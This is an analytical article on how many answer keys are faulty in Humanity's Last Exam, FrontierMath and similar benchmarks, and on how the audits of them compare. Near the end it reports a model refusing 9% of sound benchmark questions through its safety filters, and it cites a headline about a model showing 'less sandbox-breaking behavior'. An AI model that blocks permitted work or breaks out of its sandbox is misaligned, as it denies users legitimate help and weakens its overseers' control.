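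But the question is only whether anyone has recorded it, so a single paper would prove the writer right, and failing to find that paper does not contradict the writer's answer. If many of the 29% are like this one, the true error rate is lower.

FutureHouse had a commercial reason to find errors. Rodriques called PaperQA2, when he announced it, the first agent with superhuman performance on a range of literature-search tasks. An audit in which such an agent helps catch mistakes that human reviewers missed is good advertising. FutureHouse also publishes its own benchmarks, including LAB-Bench and BixBench. However, it published the questions it accepted and examples of those it disputed, so other specialists can check its judgement.

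### The organisers' recheck

Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper in September 2025. They had their own reviewers examine a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions that FutureHouse had proposed, and estimated expert disagreement at about 18%. They did not report how many questions the subset contained.

The organisers had several experts review the questions and let each question's writer answer objections. If they had flagged every question to which at least one expert objected, the error rate would have been 25%. They say this rule is close to FutureHouse's method. So for about 7 questions in 100, at least one expert rejected the official answer but the objection was not upheld after discussion.

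To see how much the rule matters, suppose that 18 of 100 questions are faulty and that two experts review all 100. Each expert spots a faulty question 80% of the time and wrongly rejects a sound one 5% of the time.

| Rule for flagging a question | Faulty questions flagged | Sound questions flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one expert objects | 17 | 8 | 25 |
| Both experts object | 12 | 0 | 12 |

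With the same 18 faulty questions, the measured error rate is 25% if one expert's objection is enough to flag a question and 12% if both experts must object. Flagging after one objection is a good way to find questions that need another look, but it overstates the error rate, and each extra reviewer increases the overstatement. Requiring both experts to object misses a third of the faulty questions.

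Discussion should give a better estimate than either rule if people argue honestly and know enough. But the question writers have their own work to defend, and the organisers want their benchmark to look reliable. The ampoule question's writer had a rebuttal ready for the right answer, and a reviewer who didn't know the pharmacopoeia might well have accepted that rebuttal. The 18% could therefore be somewhat low, and the 25% is probably high.

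The organisers also argue that some outside reviewers misunderstood multiple-choice questions that ask for the most plausible option, and looked instead for published proof that an answer was correct. This is a reasonable defence of the snakefly question, but not of the oganesson or ampoule questions, which, like most of the benchmark, aren't multiple-choice. The argument also fits badly with the organisers' guidelines, which require unambiguous answers that experts in the field accept.

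Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole benchmark, equivalent to about 385 of 2,500 questions. The estimate comes from the check in which students solved questions in full, which the organisers ran in two rounds before the public release. In the first round, they looked for common features of imprecise questions, such as open-ended wording, answers that depended on rounded numbers, and writers whose submissions were often rejected. They then removed or revised questions with similar problems throughout the set, drew a new sample and checked again. The 15.4% is the rate that remained after these changes.

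The September preprint gives the sample size as 300 questions in each round, while *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version that *Nature* published in January 2026, gives it as 200. Neither size gives exactly 15.4%, since 46 out of 300 is 15.3% and 31 out of 200 is 15.5%. Perhaps the final sample was a few questions smaller. The 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 20% with 200 questions and about 11% to 20% with 300.

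The descriptions of the auditors also differ. They are expert reviewers from leading research universities in the part of the preprint that reports the 15.4%, but students from top universities in the *Nature* version. The difference matters because a student who can't solve a question about Tiberian Hebrew, for example, can't tell whether its answer key is wrong.

Phan and colleagues say this level of disagreement is in line with other well-known benchmarks. It is about twice the highest published estimate for GPQA Diamond.

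They planned to correct the remaining faults through regular updates to HLE-Rolling. According to the *Nature* version, researchers could move to it once models began to reach the "noise ceiling" of the original set. Until then, researchers can compare new scores on the original set with old ones, but its remaining faulty items will affect both.

### What Alibaba's team did to 2,500 items

HLE-Verified, the corrected version from Zhai and colleagues, covers every subject. In the first of two stages, outside experts judged whether each item's question, answer and explanation were valid. Several leading models also tried each question eight times, and software compared their answers with the key. Experts at Alibaba then reviewed these results and kept an item only if they had positive evidence that both the question and the answer were sound.

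If strong models kept failing a question, the team could send it back to the experts to check whether the answer key was wrong or the wording incomplete. The first stage left 668 questions, about 27% of the benchmark, unchanged.

In the second stage, two teams of outside experts separately proposed repairs to the items that looked faulty but fixable. They corrected the question first, then the explanation, then the answer, and tried to preserve what the item was meant to test. Models suggested further repairs, and experts at Alibaba chose or combined the proposals, making as few changes as possible. The audit team attempted this only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought it could verify the results. It revised 1,143 items and left 689 undecided.

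Some of the published corrections are easy to follow:

- In a medical question, a patient had a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The original key put the damage in the reticular formation, a network running through the brainstem. The auditors changed it to the midbrain, where the nerve originates.
- In a chemistry question about a complex of three protein molecules and three lipid molecules, the stated masses were inconsistent, so no lipid could fit. After the auditors corrected them, the lipid's mass came out at 1,501 daltons, which matches cardiolipin, a common membrane lipid.
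- A geometry question asked for a formula for the dimension of a certain space of differential forms. The auditors worked out some small cases and found that the original formula failed. Their replacement is n(n + 1)/2. For n = 1 it gives 1, which a direct calculation confirms.

### How many revisions could change a score

Zhai and colleagues revised 1,143 of the 2,500 items (46%), but this isn't an error rate, because many of the revisions changed only the explanation. They don't say how many changed the question or the answer key, but their test results on the text-only questions allow a rough estimate. They report each model's gain on all of these questions and, separately, its gain on those where they had changed the question or key.

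If scores on the other questions stayed the same, then:

gain on the whole set = share of changed items × gain on the changed items

GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole set and 38.04 on the changed items, which implies that the changed items make up 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the set. The gains for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and two Claude models also give 26%. The gains in the paper's table give 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 24% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but the paper's text reports noticeably different gains for those two, which give 27% and 26%.

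About 86% of the benchmark's questions have no image, and the auditors changed the question or the answer key in 26% of those, or roughly 560. If they changed questions with images at the same rate, the total is about 650. The other 490 or so of the 1,143 revisions would then have changed only the explanation, which couldn't affect any score.

The team tested eight models five times on each question and reports average gains of 7 to 10 points on the whole set and 30 to 40 points on the changed items. The table shows the seven models for which the team gives detailed results. The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that 26% of the items changed.

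| Model | Whole set, before and after | Changed items, before and after | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 19% → 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 20% → 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 14% → 52% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 39% | 14% → 48% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30% → 38% | 14% → 48% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% → 36% | 8% → 47% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% → 29% | 8% → 43% | 24% |

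Faulty questions matter on Humanity's Last Exam even when scores are low, unlike on GPQA Diamond. Before the corrections, GPT-5.2 missed about two-thirds of the questions. The auditors later changed the question or answer key for about a third of those it missed.

The corrected items were also easier than the rest. Grok 4.1 got 43% of them right, but only about 24% of the others. One likely reason is that the model filter let easy questions through if their answer keys were wrong. Another is that the rest include the undecided items, some of which are presumably faulty.

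The undecided items can't explain the whole difference for Grok. If they make up the same share of the text-only questions as of the full set, and Grok missed every one, it would still have scored only about 38% on the remaining unchanged items. A third possibility is that the corrections favor answers that models tend to give, since models helped propose them.

The corrections also change how overconfident models appear. Models state their confidence in each answer, and calibration error measures how far that confidence is from their accuracy. Phan and colleagues found large errors because models were often sure of answers that were wrong according to the key. After Zhai and colleagues' corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on the changed items and from 45 to 36 on the whole set. If the corrections are right, some of the confidence that had looked excessive was justified.

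### Differences between subjects

Among the items that did not pass the first stage, Zhai and colleagues judged 36.8% of the answers in mathematics and 38.2% in biology and medicine to be wrong. Across the benchmark, 1,832 of the 2,500 items, or 73%, did not pass. If that share was the same in every subject, about 27% of all mathematics answers, 28% of all biology and medicine answers and at most 24% of all chemistry answers were wrong.

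In physics, engineering, the humanities and the social sciences, the auditors found fewer than 30% of the remaining answers valid and couldn't decide on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters, so the audit is weak evidence of how reliable the answers in those subjects are. The team also limited its repairs to fields where it felt able to check the result, which left out engineering and the humanities altogether.

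Other percentages in the paper are shares of the faults that the team found in revised items, so they don't measure how many items had faults. In computer science, 94.6% of the faults in questions involved notation, formatting or terminology. In biology and medicine, 97.2% of the faults in answers were wrong answers rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted ones.

These proportions help explain the changes in scores. Among items whose question or key changed, accuracy rose most in physics and in biology and medicine, and less in chemistry and computer science. A good model may still find the right answer to a computer science question with a missing symbol, but it nearly always loses the point when the key to a medical question is wrong.

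The paper has some errors of its own. Besides the mismatches between table and text, it lists identical original scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking on both sets of items, which may be a copying mistake. It describes the most common fault in mathematical explanations as "missing information" in one place, but its numbered list of faults defines that category as a contradiction of established facts. These errors don't affect the corrected answers, but they are a reason not to rely on the decimals in the paper's figures.

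Alibaba also has an interest in the results, because two of the eight models tested were its own Qwen models. There is little sign that this helped them. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained about as much from the corrections as its rivals did. The order of the seven models in the table stayed the same, except that Claude Opus 4.5 went from a tie with Qwen3-Max-Thinking to a slight lead.

### Why the error rates differ

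| Audit | Items covered | What counted as a fault | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, July 2025 | 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions | Published research contradicts the answer | A literature-search agent and outside experts | 29% |
| Organisers, September 2025 | Biology, chemistry and health questions, number not given | Disagreement that remains after discussion | Several reviewers, with replies from the writers | 18%, or 25% if one objection is enough |
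| Organisers, whole set | A sample of 200 or 300 questions | Disagreement that remains after discussion | Students, writers and organisers | 15.4% |
| Zhai and colleagues, February 2026 | All 2,500 items | A fault in the question, answer or explanation | Outside experts and Alibaba's own, with help from models | 668 kept, 1,143 revised, 689 undecided; question or key changed in about 26% of text-only items |

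In chemistry and biology, most of the gap between FutureHouse's error rate and the organisers' comes from how they treated disagreement among reviewers. The organisers' rate rose from 18% to 25% when a single objection was enough to count an answer as wrong. The remaining 4-point gap is within the sampling error of an audit this size. HLE-Verified's rough estimates, 28% for biology and medicine and at most 24% for chemistry, are closer to FutureHouse's 29% than to the organisers' 18%.

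The choice of subjects explains less of the difference between the audits' error rates than one might expect. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of the benchmark. Even if FutureHouse's error rate was right for those subjects and the organisers' rate was right for all the others, the rate for the whole benchmark would be only about 17%.

The gap is larger for the whole benchmark. The organisers estimated an error rate of 15.4%, while Zhai and colleagues changed the question or the answer key in 26% of text-only items. Sampling error can't explain the difference, since the upper end of the organisers' interval is about 20%. But the 26% includes changes to notation and wording that may never have affected a model's score.

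The scores give an idea of how many faults mattered. GPT-5.2 got 14.4% of the changed items right before the corrections and 52.5% after. The two scores would have been the same if the faults had made no difference, and the earlier score would have been zero if every fault had made the official answer unreachable. The earlier score was 28% of the later one, which suggests that the fault blocked a correct answer in about 72% of the changed items, or 19% of all the text-only questions. The same calculation for the other six models gives between 16% and 22%.

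This assumes that the corrections are right, that models never match a wrong answer in the key by accident, and that the items with serious faults would otherwise have been about as hard as those with trivial ones. Even so, it brings the two whole-set audits much closer together and suggests that the organisers' 15.4% is nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the middle, especially as the 16% to 22% leaves out any faults among the undecided items.

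Those 689 items are the largest remaining uncertainty. At GPQA's rate of $100 an hour, paying two suitable specialists to spend an hour each on every item would cost about $138,000, slightly more than all of GPQA cost.

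## 2026: An AI-assisted review finds errors in 42% of FrontierMath

In 2026, Epoch AI used AI models to check FrontierMath, its own benchmark, for errors. By June it had corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. In October 2025, it had known of uncorrected errors in only 2%. Outsiders had prompted the rechecks of Humanity's Last Exam, but Epoch AI audited FrontierMath itself because few people outside Epoch AI and OpenAI can read the problems.

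### From two repairs to a second version

In January 2026, Epoch AI found that two of the 48 private problems in Tier 4 were faulty while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, according to its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that one problem had a fault in its checking code. Epoch AI regraded the old replies, and five OpenAI models or settings got credit for it. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch AI gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it. Together, the two problems are worth about 4 percentage points, and the record at the time was 31%.

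Epoch AI also corrected one of the ten sample problems it had published from the easier tiers. Several models had answered 281,718,171,540, which was right for the problem as printed, but the writer had meant to ask something else.

On 11 May, Epoch AI announced on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the benchmark's main page, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were right and promised new scores after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June.

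| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected | Problems left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

If the June count leaves out the two January repairs, 21 of the 50 Tier 4 problems had a fault at some point, which is also 42%.

Epoch AI repaired nearly all the faulty problems in Tiers 1–3 but dropped 7 of the 19 faulty ones in Tier 4. It doesn't explain why, but a Tier 4 problem can take an expert weeks to solve, so there may be no quick way to correct a wrong answer.

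The total also grew between May and June. A third of 350 is about 117 problems, and Epoch AI didn't think all of those flags were valid, yet its June count was 147. So at least 30 of the problems it changed were not among those flagged in May. The models may have flagged more problems after May, or the human reviewers may have found faults the models missed. The June count may also include milder faults than the "fatal" ones in the May notice.

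### What Epoch AI has published about the audit

Epoch AI has published very little about the errors. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), its newsletter announcing version 2, calls them "small but critical errors". Presumably they were small mistakes in the text that caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Epoch AI could repair 135 of the 147 faulty problems, which is consistent with the errors being small.

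Epoch AI has not said which models reviewed the problems, how many times they attempted each one, or whether they saw the answer key. It has also not said who the human reviewers were or how many flags they rejected. It has not published a breakdown of the faults into wrong keys, unclear statements and bad checking code. *AI in math*, Epoch AI's list of its publications on the subject, does not include the audit.

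*FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a humorous commentary, is more specific about the errors. It lists lost signs, off-by-one answers, and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking code, and adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of them. All of this is plausible, because a lost sign is both small and critical, but the commentary gives no source for it.

The missing breakdown matters because the 42% covers every problem in which Epoch AI addressed an error, and some of the 135 corrections may have only tidied up wording that no model had misread. In Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues revised 46% of the items but changed the question or key in only about 26%. The rise in FrontierMath scores suggests that a large share of its corrections did affect results.

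The cost is also unknown, but the cost of a search for faults can be estimated. GPT-5.5 costs $30 per million output tokens, according to gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5*, and Epoch AI ends an attempt at a FrontierMath problem after a million tokens. One attempt therefore costs at most $30, and eight attempts at each of the 350 problems cost at most $84,000. Paying a mathematician to attempt each problem once, for five hours, would cost about $109,000 at the $62.50 an hour implied by Epoch AI's job advertisement.

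### Why human reviewers had found so little

In 2024, second reviewers for Epoch AI checked a random subsample of the problems and found errors in about 1 in 20. If that subsample was like the set audited in 2026, they caught about one in eight of the problems that had errors.

Chance in the selection of problems can't explain the gap. Epoch AI hasn't given the size of the subsample, but suppose the reviewers checked 50 problems and found three faulty. If 42% of all problems were faulty and the reviewers recognised every fault, they should have found about 21. The chance of finding three or fewer is about 1 in 80 million. Even if they checked only 20 problems and found one faulty, the chance of finding one or fewer would be about 1 in 3,500.

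The figure of one in eight is rough. Three faults in a sample of 50 give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17% for the share of problems in which such reviewers would find a fault. Dividing that range by 42% gives a catch rate of 3% to 39%. On these assumptions, the reviewers missed at least six in ten faults and possibly more than nine in ten.

The benchmark also changed after 2024, and new problems may explain part of the increase, but they can't plausibly explain most of it. One early version had 180 problems, and Epoch AI later added more of the difficult ones. If 5% of those 180 problems, or nine, were faulty and all 180 stayed in the final set of 300, then 119 of the other 120 would have had to be faulty to reach the 128 that Epoch AI changed in Tiers 1–3.

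The definitions may differ too. The 2024 reviewers counted errors "requiring correction", which sounds similar to the 2026 definition, but they may have let some imprecise statements pass that the later audit counted. On the other hand, Epoch AI presumably corrected the errors that its second reviewers found and any that people reported for the bounty. If so, more than 42% of the problems had an error at some time.

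The most likely explanation is that the 2024 reviewers read solutions without working out the answers themselves. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*. While they were cleaning up Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, a mathematician with a PhD-level background went through the whole set twice to check that each problem was solvable. The team later looked closely at 100 disputed answers and found three more badly posed problems, whose ambiguity became clear only when they tried to solve them.

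In 2024, Epoch AI compared FrontierMath's error rate with that of ImageNet, in which about 6% of the labels are wrong or doubtful. The comparison no longer holds, because the new figure of 42% is seven times as high. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, still applies the comparison to the new figure.

### Scores before and after

Epoch AI reports that all scores are higher on version 2 and that the ranking of models is similar. At release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

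If no model could match a faulty answer key, the highest possible score on version 1 was about 57% on Tiers 1–3 and 62% on Tier 4. Before the audit, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Its 50% score may therefore mean that it solved 87% of the sound problems in Tiers 1–3.

The faults had also misled Epoch AI. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI assumed that 10% of the problems were faulty and concluded that another 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. But the unsolved 43% is almost the same as the share of problems that later needed correcting or removing. Many of the problems that seemed out of reach were probably faulty, though the two groups can't have been identical,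 since some sound problems really were hard and some faults will have left the answer reachable.

Few direct comparisons of one model on both versions are available. GPT-5.2 scored 32% on version 2 of Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, and 17% on version 1, according to an Epoch AI chart in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Epoch AI's page also lists a score of 20% for an OpenAI model that, judging by its release date of 7 October 2025, is GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI had originally given GPT-5 Pro 13%, and the January repair to the checking code would have raised that to 15%.

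Secondary sources report a much larger jump for GPT-5.5, from 35.4% at its launch in April to 72.5% on version 2. The arithmetic makes it hard to believe Digital Applied's explanation that the earlier version had been marking the model's correct answers as wrong.

GPT-5.5's score rose from 35.4%, or 17 of the 48 private problems, to 72.5%. Version 2 has 41 private problems, but 72.5% corresponds to 29 of 40, perhaps because one run failed. The model therefore solved 12 more problems, the same number that Epoch AI corrected. The corrections alone could have produced that gain only if the model missed all 12 before, solved all 12 afterwards, and lost none of its earlier points.

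If all 12 corrected problems are private, then the other 29 private problems stayed the same, and GPT-5.5 had solved 17 of those 29, or 59%. At that rate, it would solve about seven of the corrected problems, and its new score would also be 59%. Its chance of solving all 12 would be about 1 in 600. The table applies the same calculation to the other models.

| Model | Version 1 of Tier 4 | Version 2 of Tier 4 | Predicted from the corrections |
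|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 15% (7 of 48) | 20% (8 of 41) | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% (8 of 48) | 32% (13 of 41) | 28% |
| Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician | 48% (23 of 48) | 75.6% (31 of 41) | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% (17 of 48) | 72.5% (29 of 40) | 59% |

The predictions are close for the first three models, so corrections and removals could account for their gains, but GPT-5.5 gained about 14 points more than predicted. The figures for the AI co-mathematician come from Digital Applied, which notes that the co-mathematician's first run had no limit on computing power, unlike the other models' first runs.

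Part of the excess could come from the model filter, which lets easy problems through if their answer keys are wrong. Once the answers are corrected, those problems would be easier than the rest.

Different run settings are another possible cause. Epoch AI ran its version 2 tests with its standard software and the models' maximum reasoning effort, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The April score may come from a lower effort setting or from OpenAI's own software. Epoch AI and OpenAI have obtained different FrontierMath scores for the same model before. Results also vary by chance from run to run. In ten additional runs of GPT-5.4 on Tier 4, one solved a problem that no model had solved before.

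Faulty problems may also have affected an earlier check of whether OpenAI benefits from having access to some of the problems. On version 1, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI has and 11 of the 20 that Epoch AI withholds from it. Epoch AI says the difference isn't statistically significant. But if a larger share of the 28 were faulty, that would lower the score on them and could hide a real advantage. Epoch AI has not said how many of the 19 faulty problems were in each group.

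The ranking probably stayed similar because hardly any model will match a wrong twelve-digit number, so FrontierMath's faults lower every model's score in much the same way. With 43% of the problems faulty, a 10-point lead on the sound ones becomes a 5.7-point lead overall. Epoch AI's statement doesn't measure how similar the two rankings are, and it covers only the models Epoch AI retested. At first these were a "selection of notable models", according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

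### How models find a faulty problem

The simplest method is to have a model solve the same problem several times without seeing the answer key. If its answers are all different, it probably can't solve the problem. If they agree with each other but not with the key, either the key is wrong or the model made the same mistake every time, because several attempts won't agree by accident on an answer like 281,718,171,540.

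How far to trust such a flag depends on how many faulty problems there are to begin with. Suppose that a model's attempts agree against the key on 60% of faulty problems and on 3% of sound ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| Faulty problems in the benchmark | Problems flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 51% |
| 20% | 14% | 83% |
| 42% | 27% | 94% |

If Epoch AI had still believed its 2024 estimate, it should have expected about half of such flags to be wrong. But the number of flags was a reason to doubt that estimate. If only 5% of the problems were faulty, a review could flag a third of all problems only by wrongly flagging almost 30% of the sound ones.

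The method also requires a model that can solve the problems. In 2024, the best models solved 2% of FrontierMath, so a model's disagreement with the answer key was not useful evidence of an error. Once models could solve most of the problems without errors, their disagreements helped identify the faulty ones. This may be why Epoch AI found many more faults in 2026 than before.

A different method needs only the record of which models got which questions right. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, which found six suspect keys in GPQA Diamond, used the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks. For each question, the researchers described a model's chance of matching the key by a curve:

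chance = floor + (limit − floor) · S( slope · (ability − difficulty) )

Here S is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The floor is roughly the chance of matching the key by guessing, and the limit is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches it. The researchers fitted the curve to each question twice, once with the limit fixed at 1, so that stronger models are more likely to match the key, and once with it fixed at 0, so that they are less likely to. If the second curve fits the results better, the question is suspect.

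Of the 200 most suspect questions, 95% had a wrong key by the researchers' standard. Of all the flagged questions, 81% were wrong or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. A much simpler rule, which ranks questions by how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, did almost as well, reaching 91.5% on the top 200. The curves therefore add a little to the information in the strongest models' disagreement.

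The researchers flagged 874 of 19,164 questions, and about 710 of those (81%) were bad. Even at an error rate of 3%, the other 18,290 questions would contain about 550 more, so the method found somewhat more than half of the bad questions.

These percentages also depend on an AI model. The researchers had GPT-5.4 combine several strong models' assessments of each question, and treated the result as the truth. They assumed that GPQA's keys were correct. The 95% precision therefore mainly shows that the statistical method agrees with strong models about which keys are wrong.

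On FrontierMath, this method would have had trouble with the hardest problems. If strong models never match a key, the key may be wrong or the problem may be too hard for them, and a reviewer can't tell which from a record of right and wrong answers. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4, no model had yet matched the key on 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. For those, a reviewer has to look at the models' answers.

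### When the marker is wrong

A wrong mark doesn't always come from a faulty problem. When an AI model does the marking, it can misjudge a correct reply.

Ballon and colleagues tested this on the 4,181 Omni-MATH problems that call for an exact answer. Omni-Judge, the AI grader supplied by the benchmark's makers, and the newer GPT-5 mini graded the same answers. They disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, or 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that the problem itself was flawed in 14. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest.

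If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge was at fault in misjudging about 280 of GPT-5's answers in these disagreements, or only 7% of the total. It may have misjudged others, because the mathematicians didn't check the answers on which both markers agreed.

In most of the mistakes, Omni-Judge failed to recognize that two expressions were equal. It rejected one fraction because the model had simplified it differently from the key. In a harder case, the key was a sum of n terms, and GPT-5 gave the formula n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. Omni-Judge rejected the formula because the key contained no rounding. The two expressions both give 4 for n = 3, and the mathematicians confirmed, with help from several AI models, that they are always equal.

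These errors can change a ranking. On the hardest problems, Gemini 3 Pro scored 12 points lower when Omni-Judge marked the answers than when GPT-5 mini did, while Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 4 points higher. With GPT-5 mini as the marker, Gemini moved into first place. GPT-5's overall score was nearly the same with either marker, probably because Omni-Judge's mistakes in GPT-5's favour cancelled out those against it.

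Even a better grading model can mark a correct answer wrong when the answer key is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reverses. But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 is 17 and 9² + 2² is 85, which is five times 17. GPT-5 gave a complete answer that included this pair. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to trust the key and marked the answer wrong, while Omni-Judge marked it right.

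So checking where two markers disagree also takes little work as a way to find faulty problems. If faulty problems caused 14% of all 338 disagreements, the comparison would have found about 47 of them from only one model's answers.

FrontierMath avoids most of these misjudgements because a program compares the answers and treats simplified and unsimplified fractions as equal. The program can still have bugs, as the January repair showed.

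### Does the correction favour the models?

An audit that starts from models' disagreements with the answer key can raise those models' scores but hardly ever lower them, because the models were already marked wrong on those questions.

The worst outcome would be an auditor replacing a correct answer with the models' wrong one. Models can share a mistake, especially if they learned from the same texts. The writer of one unsolved Tier 4 problem told Epoch AI that models probably fail because they make a plausible assumption and don't try to prove it. He had come across the problem in his own research and found that the truth was more subtle when he tried to prove the assumption. If several models make that assumption, they may all give the same wrong answer, and a hasty auditor would accept it.

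Even if every correction is right, scores can also be too high when an auditor checks only the problems where the model's answer differs from the key. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, 20 of them with wrong keys. A model solves 60 of the 80 problems with correct keys. On the other 20, it gives the right answer 15 times and the writer's wrong answer 5 times, so it scores 65. An auditor who checks only the disagreements corrects 15 keys, and the score rises to 80. If the auditor had corrected all 20, the model would have lost the 5 points it didn't deserve and scored 75. This effect is probably small on FrontierMath, where a model seldom gives exactly the same wrong answer as the writer, but it could be larger on a multiple-choice test.

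The usual reply is that people make the final decision. This is a good reply in mathematics, because confirming an error is often far easier than finding it. It takes a few seconds to check that 9 and 2 satisfy the condition above, though neither the problem's writers nor the people who cleaned up the set had noticed. If a model flags a lost sign on the third page of a solution, a mathematician can check that page.

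But a tired reviewer may also approve a fluent argument without following it, much as reviewers approve doubtful answers in Jin and colleagues' "lazy consensus". Reviewers could guard against this by comparing the two solutions without knowing which was the model's. It would also help to know how many flags Epoch AI's mathematicians rejected. If they rejected one in five, they were probably reading carefully, but accepting every flag would be a reason to worry.

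Scores from other developers' models provide some evidence about whether the corrected keys are right. The commentary claims that GPT-5.5 found many of the faults. Even if it did, the corrections didn't put it in first place, because Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 13 points higher on Tier 4. Fable 5 also matched about 36 of the 41 private keys in that tier. Those answers are nearly impossible to guess, so the matches are good evidence that the keys are right, unless models from both companies make the same mistakes. A similar ranking doesn't rule out shared mistakes, because an error in the key that all the models also make would raise all their scores.

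The best way to answer the objection is to check problems that no model has flagged. Mathematicians could solve a random 50 of the 203 problems that the audit left unchanged, without seeing the answer key. At five hours each, this would take 250 hours and cost about $15,600. If they found no faults, the error rate among the unflagged problems would probably be below 6%. If they found several, Epoch AI would know that its models had missed errors.

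Epoch AI has not reported a check of this kind, although the increase from about 117 flagged problems in May to 147 in June may mean that its reviewers also checked unflagged problems. As of 17 November 2026, the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* listed no further corrections.

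## Late 2026: Scores near the ceiling and tests without an expert's answer key

By September 2026, AI models had solved every problem in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier, at least once, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the top score was about 5%. The models had together solved three problems by then, partly by relying on correct assumptions they hadn't justified.

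Such high scores also suggest that few of the answer keys are wrong, unless the models have seen the answers or make the same mistakes as the writers.

### The latest scores

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a score of 97.6% on version 2 of Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%. Epoch AI presumably took part in the run, because it withholds some of those problems from OpenAI, but the published figure is OpenAI's.

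Artificial Analysis measured Astra's score on GPQA Diamond as 96.3% at one effort setting and 96.1% at another. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was next at 95.3%. Vellum, an AI software company, republishes Anthropic's own Humanity's Last Exam figures for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Benchmark | Model | Score | Who reported it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis | October 2026 |
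| FrontierMath Tier 4, version 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | OpenAI | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, version 2 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | Epoch AI | June 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | Anthropic | September 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | Anthropic | September 2026 |

Anthropic's figures for Humanity's Last Exam may be hard to compare with other people's. Anthropic gives 57.8% for the earlier Fable 5, while Artificial Analysis measured 53%. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions because of its safety filters. If Artificial Analysis marked those as wrong, Fable 5 got 58% of the questions it did answer right, and the two figures agree. But Artificial Analysis (2026) describes a set-up in which another model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer the blocked questions.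 Opus 4.8 scored about 46% on the benchmark, so if it answered them, Fable 5 got only about 54% of the other questions right, and most of the gap between the two figures remains.

A safety filter can therefore lower a model's score by blocking sound questions that the model knows how to answer. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November and recorded about 40% fewer blocks on biology requests than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 could score higher on science questions for that reason alone.

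### What a matched answer shows about the key

Astra missed one of the 41 private Tier 4 problems. If it worked out its answers by itself, at most one of those problems has an answer key that a correct solution wouldn't match.

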